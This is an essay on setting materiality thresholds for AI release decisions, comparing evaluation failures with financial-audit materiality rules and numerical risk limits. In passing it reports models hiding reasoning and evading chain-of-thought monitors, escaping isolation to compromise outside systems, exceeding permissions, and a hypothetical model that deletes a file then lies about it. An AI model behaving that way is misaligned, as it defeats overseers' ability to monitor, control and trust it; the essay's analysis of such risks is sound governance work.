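# Which evaluation failures should block an AI model's release: setting materiality thresholds

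## Evaluations and the decision to release a model

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what people can make it do despite its safeguards. Companies run many evaluations before they release a model, and every model does badly on some of them. An evaluation failure is a result worse than the developer, a regulator or a stated rule wants. After most failures, the developer reports the result, perhaps works on the problem for the next version, and releases the model anyway. Some failures do stop a release. OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar," as Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). A blocking failure stops a release until the developer fixes it or someone with the authority formally overrides the decision.

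### Capability, behavior and safeguards

Evaluations come in three kinds. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure whether a model has skills that could contribute to severe harm. For example, Anthropic tested whether its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. According to the *System Card* (2026), the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon, but it could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

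Behavior evaluations measure whether a model tends to keep to its task, respect security limits and report honestly on its work, including when nobody is trying to misuse it. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI tested it on more than 54,000 simulated tasks drawn from the company's own use of Codex, its coding assistant. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior (conduct that departs from what the developer or user intends) as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Besides fixed tests, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which testers actively look for bad behavior.

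Safeguard evaluations measure how hard it is to get past a model's protections, such as its training to refuse certain requests, or classifiers, which are separate programs that screen its inputs and outputs. Evaluators usually test these protections by attacking them. For Astra, OpenAI retried jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model to do what it should refuse) from earlier rounds of testing and used automated attackers to look for new ones.

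The meaning of a bad result depends on the type of evaluation. A high score on a capability evaluation is a reason for safeguards, not a malfunction. For example, the ability to find security flaws helps an attacker break into a system, but it also helps the owner repair it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes this point central to its case for getting such models to defenders quickly. Making the model worse at all security work would hurt defenders too.

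A high rate of unauthorized actions, by contrast, is a defect. The customer did not ask for the actions and gains nothing from them. Screening customers more carefully will not prevent them, so the developer has to change the model or monitor it more closely. The seriousness of a safeguard failure depends on the capability behind the safeguard. A jailbreak that gets a weak model to discuss pathogens may yield nothing beyond what is in a textbook, but the same jailbreak is an emergency if the model can guide a novice through a synthesis. Percentages from different kinds of evaluation therefore cannot be compared as though they measured the same danger.

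### The steps of a decision

Companies differ in the details, but a release decision usually goes through these steps: tests, comparison with a standard, safeguards, an estimate of the remaining risk, sign-off and publication. GPT-6 Astra is a convenient example because OpenAI published a good deal about it.

To decide whether to release a model, the developer must compare its test scores with a standard. For dangerous capabilities, that standard is usually in a safety framework, a developer's published policy on testing for severe risks and acting on the results. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had such policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the policy requires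 stronger safeguards. A slightly different group of nine stated conditions for halting a planned deployment. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes the basic process, in which developers specify risk thresholds beforehand, commit to particular protections at each, and are prepared to pause if the protections are not ready.

OpenAI has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High when its capabilities significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI then requires safeguards before deployment. A model reaches Critical when its capabilities open a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and the safeguards must then be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concludes that Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, after an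 earlier assessment that it might. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released it, which the company's framework allows if the safeguards are good enough.

These frameworks began as voluntary promises, which have since changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level, and in February 2026 it issued a substantially rewritten policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July, has separate chapters on risk reports and on a roadmap for safety work, and provides for external review of the reports. The law now covers part of this practice. California's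 Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they define and assess their thresholds, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories for measurable tiers of risk. OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May to show how its practices align with both.

Behavior results often have no comparable threshold. OpenAI's overview of Astra compares most of them with GPT-5.6 Sol's results, so readers can tell whether the model is better or worse than the last one, but not what level would have been unacceptable.

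The next step is to add safeguards. For Astra, these included stricter isolation inside the company, encryption of saved copies of the model, monitoring of its full working record, and training that makes it more cautious with users whom OpenAI flags as potentially high risk. The company then tested whether these safeguards would withstand attack.

Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. It is never zero, and developers mostly express it in words. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior as "low rather than very low," and released the model. OpenAI found that Astra was better able than Sol to control its chain of thought, the reasoning that it writes out as it works, and less likely to put incriminating information there. This weakens any monitor that relies on reading the chain of thought. When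 testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI noted that the evidence came largely from artificial tests like these, and that Astra violated restrictions less often than Sol overall. It disclosed that this measure of safety had worsened from Sol to Astra, and released Astra anyway. Whether that was right depends on how much weight the reduced visibility into the model's reasoning deserves, which no threshold in the overview settles.

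After the evaluations, someone must approve the model's release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends the level and type of safeguards, senior leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. All of these people belong to the organization that built the model.

Finally, the developer publishes a system card, which reports the model's evaluations and safeguards. The card can be candid. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, for example, describes the results on its standard safety tests as mixed compared with the preceding model. But the card appears with the release, so outsiders read about the failures only after the company has decided that none of them should block the release.

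### Between release and refusal

A developer that finds a serious failure has options between ignoring it and abandoning the model. It can delay the release while it gathers evidence or works on a repair. It can also retrain the model, limit access to certain users or uses, or add monitoring and proceed.

A developer often responds to a problem with several measures in turn. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model took unwanted actions that the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents, trained the model to retain its instructions over long tasks, added a monitor that can interrupt a session, and then restored limited access.

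Anthropic now uses limited access regularly. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the June 2026 release of one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with safeguards that send queries on some topics to a less capable model. Claude Mythos 5, which has some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company kept this split in November and let organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research apply for the less restricted version.

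Restricting access suits a dangerous capability because it limits the capability to people who are likely to use it well. It helps much less with a behavior failure, because a model that exceeds its instructions will do so even when the user is a vetted hospital. Monitoring suits that problem better. OpenAI extended it to every external use in which Astra operates tools, which it said takes significant computing power.

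### Use inside the company

Developers usually use a model internally before releasing it to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Once staff start using a model outside its isolated research environment, it can access the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. Before that step, OpenAI tests whether the model bypasses security restrictions, and replays records of past coding sessions to see how it would have behaved.

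Internal use can therefore have its own blocking failures. OpenAI's overview of Astra refers to a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use," and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the review before internal deployment. Deliberate misuse is less of a concern than in a public release, because employees are few and the company knows who they are. The model's own conduct matters more, because it is acting on the systems that build and run other models.

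Even this check can come too late. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a rule covering only public releases would not have applied to it.

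### Two possible mistakes

A decision-maker can wrongly release a model or wrongly block one, and the two mistakes harm different people.

The harm from a bad release falls largely on users, the targets of cyberattacks and the public. The developer may face lawsuits or damage to its reputation, but it also collects the revenue. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that competition makes this problem worse, since a company that only claims to care about safety may get ahead of its competitors in the short term while harming society in the long term. They argue from incentives and do not measure how companies behave, and OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company under such pressure can still hold a model back.

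When a developer wrongly blocks a model's release, it loses sales and ground to competitors. Would-be users also lose, including some whose work matters for safety. OpenAI argues that cyber defenders have a brief period in which AI could give them an advantage over attackers, and a needless delay would use up part of that period. Overcautious safeguards do similar harm on a smaller scale. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. A wrongly blocked release is also harder to notice afterward than a wrongly approved one, because nobody sees what the model would have done.

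The risk a developer will accept in releasing a model depends on how much of the possible loss it bears. Let *p* be the probability that a model is unfit for release, *L* the loss from releasing an unfit model, and *D* the loss from stopping a fit one. Releasing has an expected loss of *pL*, and stopping has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*D*, so stopping is better whenever *p* is greater than *D*/(*L* + *D*). If *L* is 99 times *D*, someone who counts every loss should stop the release at any probability above 1%. A developer that bears all of *D* but only a tenth of *L* would, acting in its own interests, release the model unless the probability exceeded about 9%. These figures are invented, and *L* is very hard to estimate for a rare catastrophe, but the developer's threshold is always higher when it bears all of *D* and only part of *L*.

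### What "serious enough" includes

Deciding whether a failure is serious enough to block a release means asking how bad the result would be in real use, how likely the failure is given the number of users and the safeguards in place, how certain those two estimates are, and who should decide. The results of a failure can range from a deleted file to a working pathogen.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report treats some of these separately. It argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that catastrophic harm would probably be mitigated. It also lists ways the assessment could be wrong, including that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes. Anthropic attributed the move from "very low" to "low" to increased uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.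 Two careful people can accept the same test result and still disagree about the release, because one doubts the estimate of likelihood and the other doubts that the developer should be making that estimate.

Financial auditors have argued for decades over a similar problem, which they call materiality. An error is material if it is large or important enough to influence a reasonable user's decision. There are four main ways to decide which failures should block an AI model's release. A developer or regulator can set numerical limits in advance, so that any result outside them blocks the release. It can have people judge each failure in context, including factors a score leaves out, such as whether the model concealed what it did. It can require the new model to be no worse than earlier ones. Finally, an outside body can set or apply the standard in the developer's place.

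## How financial auditors decide that an error is material

An auditor checks a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they present its finances fairly. Most audits turn up errors such as wrong figures or omissions, which auditors call misstatements. The company corrects some of them, and the auditor must then decide whether any of the rest are material. The rules for judging this come from court decisions and auditing standards and, in the United States, also from a 1999 bulletin by the securities regulator's staff.

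### The reasonable investor

The American definition of materiality comes from a takeover dispute. In 1969 National Industries bought 34% of TSC Industries, placed five nominees on its ten-member board, and proposed to acquire all of its assets. The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a joint statement recommending the deal. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued because the statement left out facts about National's control over TSC and about how good the terms were.

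In *TSC Industries, Inc., et al. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a lower court's test that counted as material every fact a reasonable shareholder *might* consider important. The Court thought this set the bar too low, since a company afraid of being sued over any small omission would bury its shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information." Under the Court's own test, an omitted fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it *would* matter to a reasonable shareholder deciding how to vote. The fact need not have changed the vote, as long as a reasonable investor would have thought it "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available."

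The importance of a fact therefore depends on what else the reader knows. The joint statement did not mention that National's president chaired TSC's board. The Court would not declare that omission material without a trial, because the statement disclosed the 34% stake and the five directors, which already told shareholders that National had influence. If the companies had also left out the stake and the directors, the Court added, the statement would have been materially misleading beyond dispute.

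How much a missing fact mattered is often in doubt. The Court resolved such doubts in favor of the shareholders whom the law protects, partly because management controls what goes into the statement.

### Events that may not happen

The TSC test is harder to apply to something that may never happen than to settled facts, such as who owns what. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic, Inc., et al. v. Levinson, et al* (1988) concerned a company that publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger. Its officers had been discussing one with representatives of Combustion Engineering since 1976, and the two companies agreed to merge in December 1978. Shareholders who had sold their stock after the first denial sued.

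Justice Blackmun's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, rejects Basic's argument that merger talks become material only when the two sides agree in principle on price and structure. That rule would have been easy to follow, but Blackmun reasoned that convenience for managers does not justify ignoring what investors care about, and that a rule that treats one event as always decisive must treat either too much or too little as material.

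The Court instead weighed the probability of the event against its magnitude. Evidence of probability includes board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and actual negotiations. Evidence of magnitude includes the size of the two companies and the likely premium over the market price. An unlikely event can be material if it is big enough. Comparing the expected losses from releasing and stopping a model also uses probability and magnitude, but it multiplies them, whereas the Court asked for a judgment on the facts of each case.

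### Setting a figure

Courts judge materiality after the event. An auditor needs a figure before starting work, because it determines how much to check and how closely.

Outside the United States, most auditors follow standards from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) or national versions of them. Under ISA 320, the IAASB's *Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (2010), auditors use professional judgment about what readers of the accounts need to set a materiality amount. The US counterpart, AS 2105, also requires auditors to set an amount. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates listed companies' auditors, first issued it as *Auditing Standard No. 11* (2010). AS 2105 quotes the TSC case rather than giving its own definition of materiality, as the accounting firm Weaver's *What Makes an Audit Issue “Material”?* points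 out. ISA 320 covers errors that "could reasonably be expected" to influence users' economic decisions.

The auditor first chooses a benchmark, a total from the accounts that readers pay attention to, and then takes a percentage of it. The Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 320 (Revised June 2016) (Updated September 2025)* (2025), a UK version of the international standard, has two examples. An auditor might use 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer, or 1% of revenue or expenses for a nonprofit. Higher or lower percentages may be right in other circumstances. If profit swings a lot from year to year, the auditor may instead use revenue, gross profit or a normal year's profit.

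Suppose that a manufacturer reports a pre-tax profit of $40 million on revenue of $600 million. The auditor might set these figures:

| Figure | How the auditor sets it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Materiality for the accounts as a whole | 5% of pre-tax profit | $2,000,000 |
| Working limit for planning tests | 75% of materiality | $1,500,000 |
| Lower limit for deals with directors' own companies | Judgment about what readers care about | $300,000 |
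| "Clearly trivial" floor | 5% of materiality | $100,000 |

The percentages in the second and fourth rows are invented for the example, and the standards do not fix them. Auditors set the working limit below materiality to leave room for errors they miss and small errors that add up. They use the lower limit for items that matter more to investors than their size suggests, such as directors' pay or a company's dealings with its own directors.

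Because of the floor, the auditor does not have to list every error. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2810* (2010), the US standard on evaluating the results of an audit, the auditor keeps a record of every misstatement found except those that are clearly trivial. This is a stricter test than "not material", because a clearly trivial error must be far smaller than the materiality threshold and inconsequential by any criterion, including its nature and circumstances. If there is any uncertainty about whether an error is trivial, the auditor treats it as not trivial. In the example, the auditor could therefore leave a duplicated invoice for $60,000 unrecorded but would have to record a theft of the same amount by the finance director.

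Suppose the auditor finds that the company booked $1.6 million of profit too early, which is 4% of profit and below the $2 million figure. The auditor records the error and asks management to correct it. If management refuses, the auditor cannot dismiss the error just because it is below $2 million. For example, the bank may have lent the company money on condition that its profit stays above $39 million. The true profit is $38.4 million, so the error would hide a breach that could let the bank demand its money back.

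The choice of benchmark also affects materiality. If the auditor had used 1% of revenue, materiality would have been $6 million, three times as much.

### The 5% rule and Staff Accounting Bulletin 99

By the late 1990s many companies and auditors treated an error below 5% as immaterial unless it involved something egregious, such as senior managers taking the company's money. Some companies exploited this rule. *Commission Staff Issues Accounting Bulletin Addressing the Concept of Materiality* (1999), a press release from the Securities and Exchange Commission, describes a growing practice of using "immaterial" adjustments to manage reported earnings. Arthur Levitt, the commission's chairman, had promised the year before that the staff would clarify its views.

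The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), usually called SAB 99, gives the staff's interpretation and is not a commission rule. It begins with a hypothetical company whose errors together overstate net income by 4%, or two cents a share. No single item is off by more than 5%, so management and the auditor conclude that the accounts can stand. The staff answered that they may not assume this, because relying solely on 5%, or on any other number, has "no basis in the accounting literature or the law."

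The staff did not object to using 5% as a first step. An error below that size is probably unimportant, and an auditor may begin with that assumption. But the size of an error is one part of the total mix. A reader's decision may also depend on what the error concerns, how it came about and what it hides, and a percentage reflects none of these. The SEC staff listed nine considerations that could make a small error material:

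- whether the item can be measured precisely or is an estimate, and how rough the estimate is
- whether the error masks a change in earnings or another trend
- whether it hides a failure to meet the forecasts of stock market analysts
- whether it turns a loss into a profit, or a profit into a loss
- whether it concerns a part of the business that the company has described as important
- whether it affects compliance with regulations
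- whether it affects compliance with loan conditions or other contracts
- whether it increases managers' pay, for example by triggering a bonus
- whether it conceals an unlawful transaction.

In five of these cases (forecasts, losses, regulations, contracts and bonuses), the error matters because it can move a figure past a threshold that somebody's decision depends on. Whether it does depends on the size of the error relative to the figure's distance from the threshold, which a percentage of profit does not measure.

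How serious a discrepancy is depends partly on how precisely the amount can be measured. A company knows almost exactly what it owes its suppliers, but it can only estimate what a pending lawsuit will cost. A discrepancy that would be serious in the supplier accounts may be unremarkable in the estimate for the lawsuit.

The SEC staff said the list was not exhaustive. The PCAOB's later standard lists sixteen factors, including the cost of making the correction, management's motives, and the risk of further undetected errors. The SEC staff also explained how to add errors together and when one may offset another. A later bulletin, SAB 108, dealt with errors carried over from earlier years.

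Companies did not welcome this approach. They had long wanted numerical tests for materiality, which would simplify disclosure decisions and make it easier to get lawsuits dismissed early. According to *The “Reasonable Investor” of Federal Securities Law* (Rose, 2017), neither the commission nor the Supreme Court was receptive, and the Court feared that bright-line tests would give companies a roadmap for fraud.

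### Small errors made on purpose

In SAB 99's second hypothetical, a company's managers deliberately misstate several items, and the misstatements are immaterial both individually and in total. The staff again concluded that managers may not do this, for two reasons.

The first is that intent can be strong evidence that an error is material, although intent alone does not make it so. A manager who nudges earnings upward presumably believes that investors will care about the difference. Investors would also want to know if management routinely misstates earnings by just less than the threshold, because any figure in the accounts could then be off by an amount that management chooses.

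The second reason, which applies whether or not an error is material, is that American securities law requires listed companies to keep books that are accurate "in reasonable detail," meaning the detail that prudent officials would want in running their own affairs. To decide whether an uncorrected error breaches this duty, the SEC staff would look at its significance, how it arose, what it would cost to correct, and whether the accounting rule was clear. A company need not spend a large sum to fix a small mistake that its systems produced in the normal course of business. But leaving even an immaterial error in place is unlikely ever to be reasonable if it is part of an effort by senior managers to manage earnings.

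A breach of this duty can be an illegal act. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor must then tell management and make sure that the board's audit committee knows about it, whether or not the effect on the accounts is material. The auditor may also have to reassess the risks of the whole audit, do more testing, or consider resigning. Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor who finds a small misstatement involving senior managers must consider whether it indicates a wider problem with their integrity. A small deliberate error can give the auditor reason to doubt management's other statements, even if it barely changes the profit figure.

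### Changes in 2025 and 2026

These tests have changed little in the past two years. The FRC updated its text of the standard in September 2025 but kept the examples of 5% of profit and 1% of revenue. The international board (IAASB) plans to revise ISA 320 but has not started. Its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules information gathering to begin in 2027 and a final standard for 2029. Its *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), updated in October, mentions new answers to questions about materiality, but they concern sustainability reports.

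The International Public Sector Accounting Standards Board (IPSASB) amended its definition of "material" in 2025, according to BDO's *IPSASB publishes an exposure draft on making materiality judgements* (2026). In April 2026 it published draft guidance, *Exposure Draft (ED) 97, IPSAS Practice Statement, Making Materiality Judgments* (2026), which describes four steps for preparers of public-sector accounts: identifying potentially material information, assessing it, organizing it and reviewing the result. The guidance would not be mandatory.

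Officials in the United States have been using materiality to argue for less disclosure. Paul Atkins, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has spoken in favor of a "materiality overlay" on its main disclosure regulation, which would let companies leave out immaterial information even where the regulation specifically asks for it (Ho, 2026, *SEC’s Atkins says no-action policy shift yields few proxy season disruptions*). The commission planned to propose reforms to the regulation in the fall. In March its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, likewise told companies that they have to disclose only the material details under new tax disclosure rules, even where their taxes exceed the thresholds in those rules (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *SEC Stresses Materiality in Corporate Income Tax Disclosures*).

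Neither change would alter how an auditor judges an error, but they show that context can count for or against treating an item as material. SAB 99 doesn't let a company dismiss an item just because it falls below a numerical threshold, and Hohl's advice allows a company to dismiss an item above one.

### What a small error reveals

Auditors' treatment of small errors as evidence is the part of their practice that carries over best to AI. In 2024 an advisory committee of the Securities and Exchange Commission discussed how SAB 99 had fared after 25 years. *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (Ho, 2024) reported two examples from Joseph Grundfest, a law professor and former commissioner. In the first, employees of the bank Wells Fargo created thousands of fake customer accounts. The bank had millions of real ones, so it was easy to reason that the fake accounts were immaterial and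 that the board did not need to hear about them. Grundfest called this "disastrous thinking." In the second, an employee embezzles $50,000 from a company with $500 billion in assets, or one ten-millionth of the total. Grundfest asked what else someone could steal if the company's controls had let that through.

The same question applies to a model that, during a test, deletes an unimportant file without permission and then reports that it touched nothing. Evaluators need to judge whether the model would do the same with a file that somebody needs, and whether anyone would find out. Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor cannot assume that an instance of error or fraud is isolated. Models call for even more caution than a dishonest bookkeeper, who is only one person, because every copy of a released model shares the tendencies of the one that failed the test.

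The inference is weaker for an evaluator in one respect. An auditor finds errors in the company's real books, but an evaluator often finds failures in an artificial scenario, which may have provoked behavior that would be rare in ordinary use. OpenAI made this point about the tests in which GPT-6 Astra sometimes evaded its monitors.

SAB 99's reasoning about intent also carries over, but to the developer rather than to the model. A developer who reruns a test, adjusts its settings or trains the model on similar questions until the score comes in just under a limit is like a manager who overstates earnings by 4.9%. Such a developer presumably knows that the limit matters to readers, which is the same inference the staff drew about managers. Concealment by the model itself is serious whether or not the model has intentions, because it makes every other reassuring result less reliable.

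The effect of an error in an AI evaluation also depends on how close the result is to a threshold. A two-point scoring mistake on a biology test hardly matters if the model is twenty points below a capability threshold, but it could change the release decision if the model is one point below.

### Where the analogy strains

Auditors can compare any accounting error with profit, or with another error, because all are measured in dollars. Failures in AI evaluations have no such common unit. Suppose that a model gives in to 2% of jailbreak attempts, exceeds its permissions in 0.5% of tasks and gives a novice modest help with a pathogen. These failures can't be added together or expressed as a percentage of one total. Multiplying the probability of each harm by its size, as the test in Basic suggests, would in principle supply a common unit. But in a merger the evidence of magnitude is largely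 public, including the companies' sizes and share prices, whereas the harm from a model's failure has to be estimated, and the estimate can be many times too high or too low. This makes the 5% rule hard to borrow. SAB 99's list is easier to borrow because it was written for features that percentages miss.

Accounting errors are also easy to correct. The manufacturer in the example only has to move $1.6 million into the following year. The PCAOB's standard requires the auditor to report errors to management promptly so that management can correct them. Materiality therefore matters mostly for errors that a company has chosen not to fix, which are common. Preeti Choudhary, an accounting professor, told the same 2024 meeting about a study of 2,500 audits of public companies from 2004 to 2015. As Ho reported, managers corrected every error in only 10% of the audits and none of them in 41%. (In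 18%, the auditor found no errors.) In less than 1% of cases, managers waived errors larger than materiality, and 12% of those companies later had to restate their accounts.

A company can correct an accounting error with a ledger entry, but a developer has to retrain the model. Retraining takes time and may fail. It can also introduce new faults, so the developer has to rerun many of the evaluations. Calling a failure material is therefore much more burdensome than calling an error material in an audit, and developers are more tempted to call it immaterial.

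The consequences also differ. If a company will not fix a material error, the auditor issues a qualified or adverse opinion, which warns readers that the accounts are unreliable, whereas a blocking failure keeps the product off the market. An audit is meant to ensure that the accounts describe the company accurately, so a company with large losses can pass by reporting them correctly. The law behind the TSC case similarly aims to let shareholders make an informed choice, even if it is a bad one.

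In its strict sense, then, materiality applies better to the system card than to the model. If the model can evade its monitors, leaving that out of the card would be a material omission. Reporting it fully and accurately would satisfy an auditor of the card but would not make the model any less dangerous.

### Who takes the place of the reasonable investor

Materiality always refers to somebody's decision, and in an audit that person is a user of the accounts. Under the FRC's text, the auditor may assume that users know something about business and accounting, study the accounts with reasonable diligence and understand that the figures are uncertain. The auditor considers what users need as a group and ignores possible effects on particular individuals.

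A hospital choosing a model could be such a reader. It can study the system card, compare products and decline to buy. But if an attacker uses the model to break into another hospital's records, the second hospital made no decision about the model and may never have heard of it. A test based on the customer's decision would miss this harm unless the customer happened to care about it. The rule about individuals would also work poorly for AI models. It makes sense for investors, whose interests in a set of accounts are broadly alike, but a model may be harmless to almost everyone and very dangerous to a few.

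Public-sector auditing offers a closer precedent. According to the same text, the main users of a public body's accounts are often legislators and regulators, who may use them for decisions that are not economic, and the needs of the public influence what is material. Legislators read these accounts on behalf of people who will never see them, and anyone who has to judge whether a model is safe to release is in roughly the same position.

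Defining materiality instead by what would change the developer's own decision would be close to circular, because any failure the developer was willing to accept would be immaterial by definition. The definition would also reflect the incentives of a company that bears only part of the possible loss.

A better substitute is a reasonable person who has to decide on the release and who counts the losses of everyone affected, including those who never use the model. Two features of the TSC test would still apply. First, the Court required that a fact *would* matter, not just that it might. That requirement suits release decisions because a standard that blocked every model with a conceivable danger would block all models. Second, the Court gave the benefit of the doubt to those the law protects, because management controlled the information. Developers control most of the information about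 their models, so there is a similar case for giving it to the people exposed to the risk.

A fact can be material under the TSC test without changing anyone's vote, since it only has to matter in the shareholder's deliberations. That threshold is sensible for deciding what belongs in a system card, but it is too low for blocking a release. A reasonable person would want to know about many failures that would not lead them to stop a release, so a failure should block one only if it is serious enough to change the decision.

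## The case for numerical limits fixed in advance

People who favor numerical limits want this reasonable person to decide before seeing any test results, and to write the decision down as a number. Suppose a developer announces in March that it will not release a coding agent that exceeds its permissions in more than 1% of test tasks, and in June the finished model scores 1.4%. Without an announced limit, the developer could easily persuade itself that 1.4% was tolerable, since launch is close and most of the failures look minor. Because it announced one, it must fix the model or publicly explain why it is breaking its own rule.

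### Why the number should come first

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) made an early argument for this approach, when only three AI companies had published policies with capability thresholds. It defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a company might decide that its model must add no more than a set number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. At the time, no company appeared to have a clear limit of this kind.

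Supporters of numerical limits argue that a company has strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, and that a limit set beforehand guards against this. A limit also obliges the company to act on its risk estimates, which it could otherwise ignore. If the company measures every danger in the same unit, such as expected deaths, it can see whether it is spending too much on one and too little on another. A regulator can also set the limit and let developers find the best way to meet it, rather than prescribe safeguards that may soon be out of date.

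Outsiders can check whether a test result exceeds a numerical limit, but they can rarely tell whether a company exercised good judgment. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and agreed that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

Shared limits would also let people compare developers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss standard tiers of risk. It found that the variety of methods made it hard to see the overall risk or each developer's contribution to it. A common limit would also make it harder for a regulator to be lenient with a favored company.

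Other dangerous industries already set numerical limits in advance. Koessler and colleagues report that in American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator considers the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

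### Limits on harm and limits on scores

A harm limit caps the harm a model may be expected to cause, for example in deaths or dollars per year. A score limit applies to a test result, like the 1% in the example above. The public cares about harm, which nobody can measure before a model's release. A developer can measure a score by then, but the score matters only if it is linked to harm.

The capability thresholds in most safety frameworks are neither of these. They describe an ability in words, and the company uses test scores to help decide whether the model has it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that such thresholds mainly capture whether harm is possible and often neglect outside factors, such as who is likely to attack. Because nobody has specified how much harm the safeguards must prevent, it is hard to say how strong they need to be.

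OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company's later *Frontier Governance Framework* includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, the older threshold is at least 40 times higher for human harm and 200 times higher for economic harm, though the comparison is rough because the older definition also counts grave injuries. OpenAI said it set the older threshold high so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

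OpenAI's much lower bar for serious harm barely changes which abilities trigger safeguards, although a lower bar should catch less capable models. The newer framework's second and third tiers for biological weapons have almost the same wording as High and Critical in the older one, and the top tiers for cyberattacks also match.

Neither figure is a harm limit, because neither has a probability attached. A model could have a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to 50 deaths in a year, and the definition would cover both. OpenAI says that it considers the probability of harm as well as its scale, and that it will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce it enough. But it puts no number on "acceptable," and it decides whether a model has reached a threshold partly through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of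 available evidence."

OpenAI is not alone in this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored another developer 4% on setting a risk tolerance, because the developer promised to bring risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level without defining either word. The paper recommended that the company state the most risk it would accept, ideally as a probability and a severity.

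### Choosing a harm limit

Even people who want numerical limits tend to leave the numbers blank. Koessler and colleagues' example about cybercriminals uses X for the damage and Y for the increase in likelihood. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, propose thresholds for eight kinds of risk, from cyberattacks to discrimination. Most of these thresholds depend on words such as "substantially," and the paper's examples of more exact wording use "x%" and "y%."

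Numerical limits are hard to set because other industries offer no consistent answer. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seemed to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, yet the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Maritime regulators borrowed a ratio of risk to benefit from aviation, using company revenue to measure the benefit. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, since many of the benefits of a scientific discovery never become revenue for anyone.

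The right number also depends on what it covers. American regulators used to limit the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three hazards: debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, about the same total. Similarly, a limit for one AI model has to be stricter than a limit for the whole industry.

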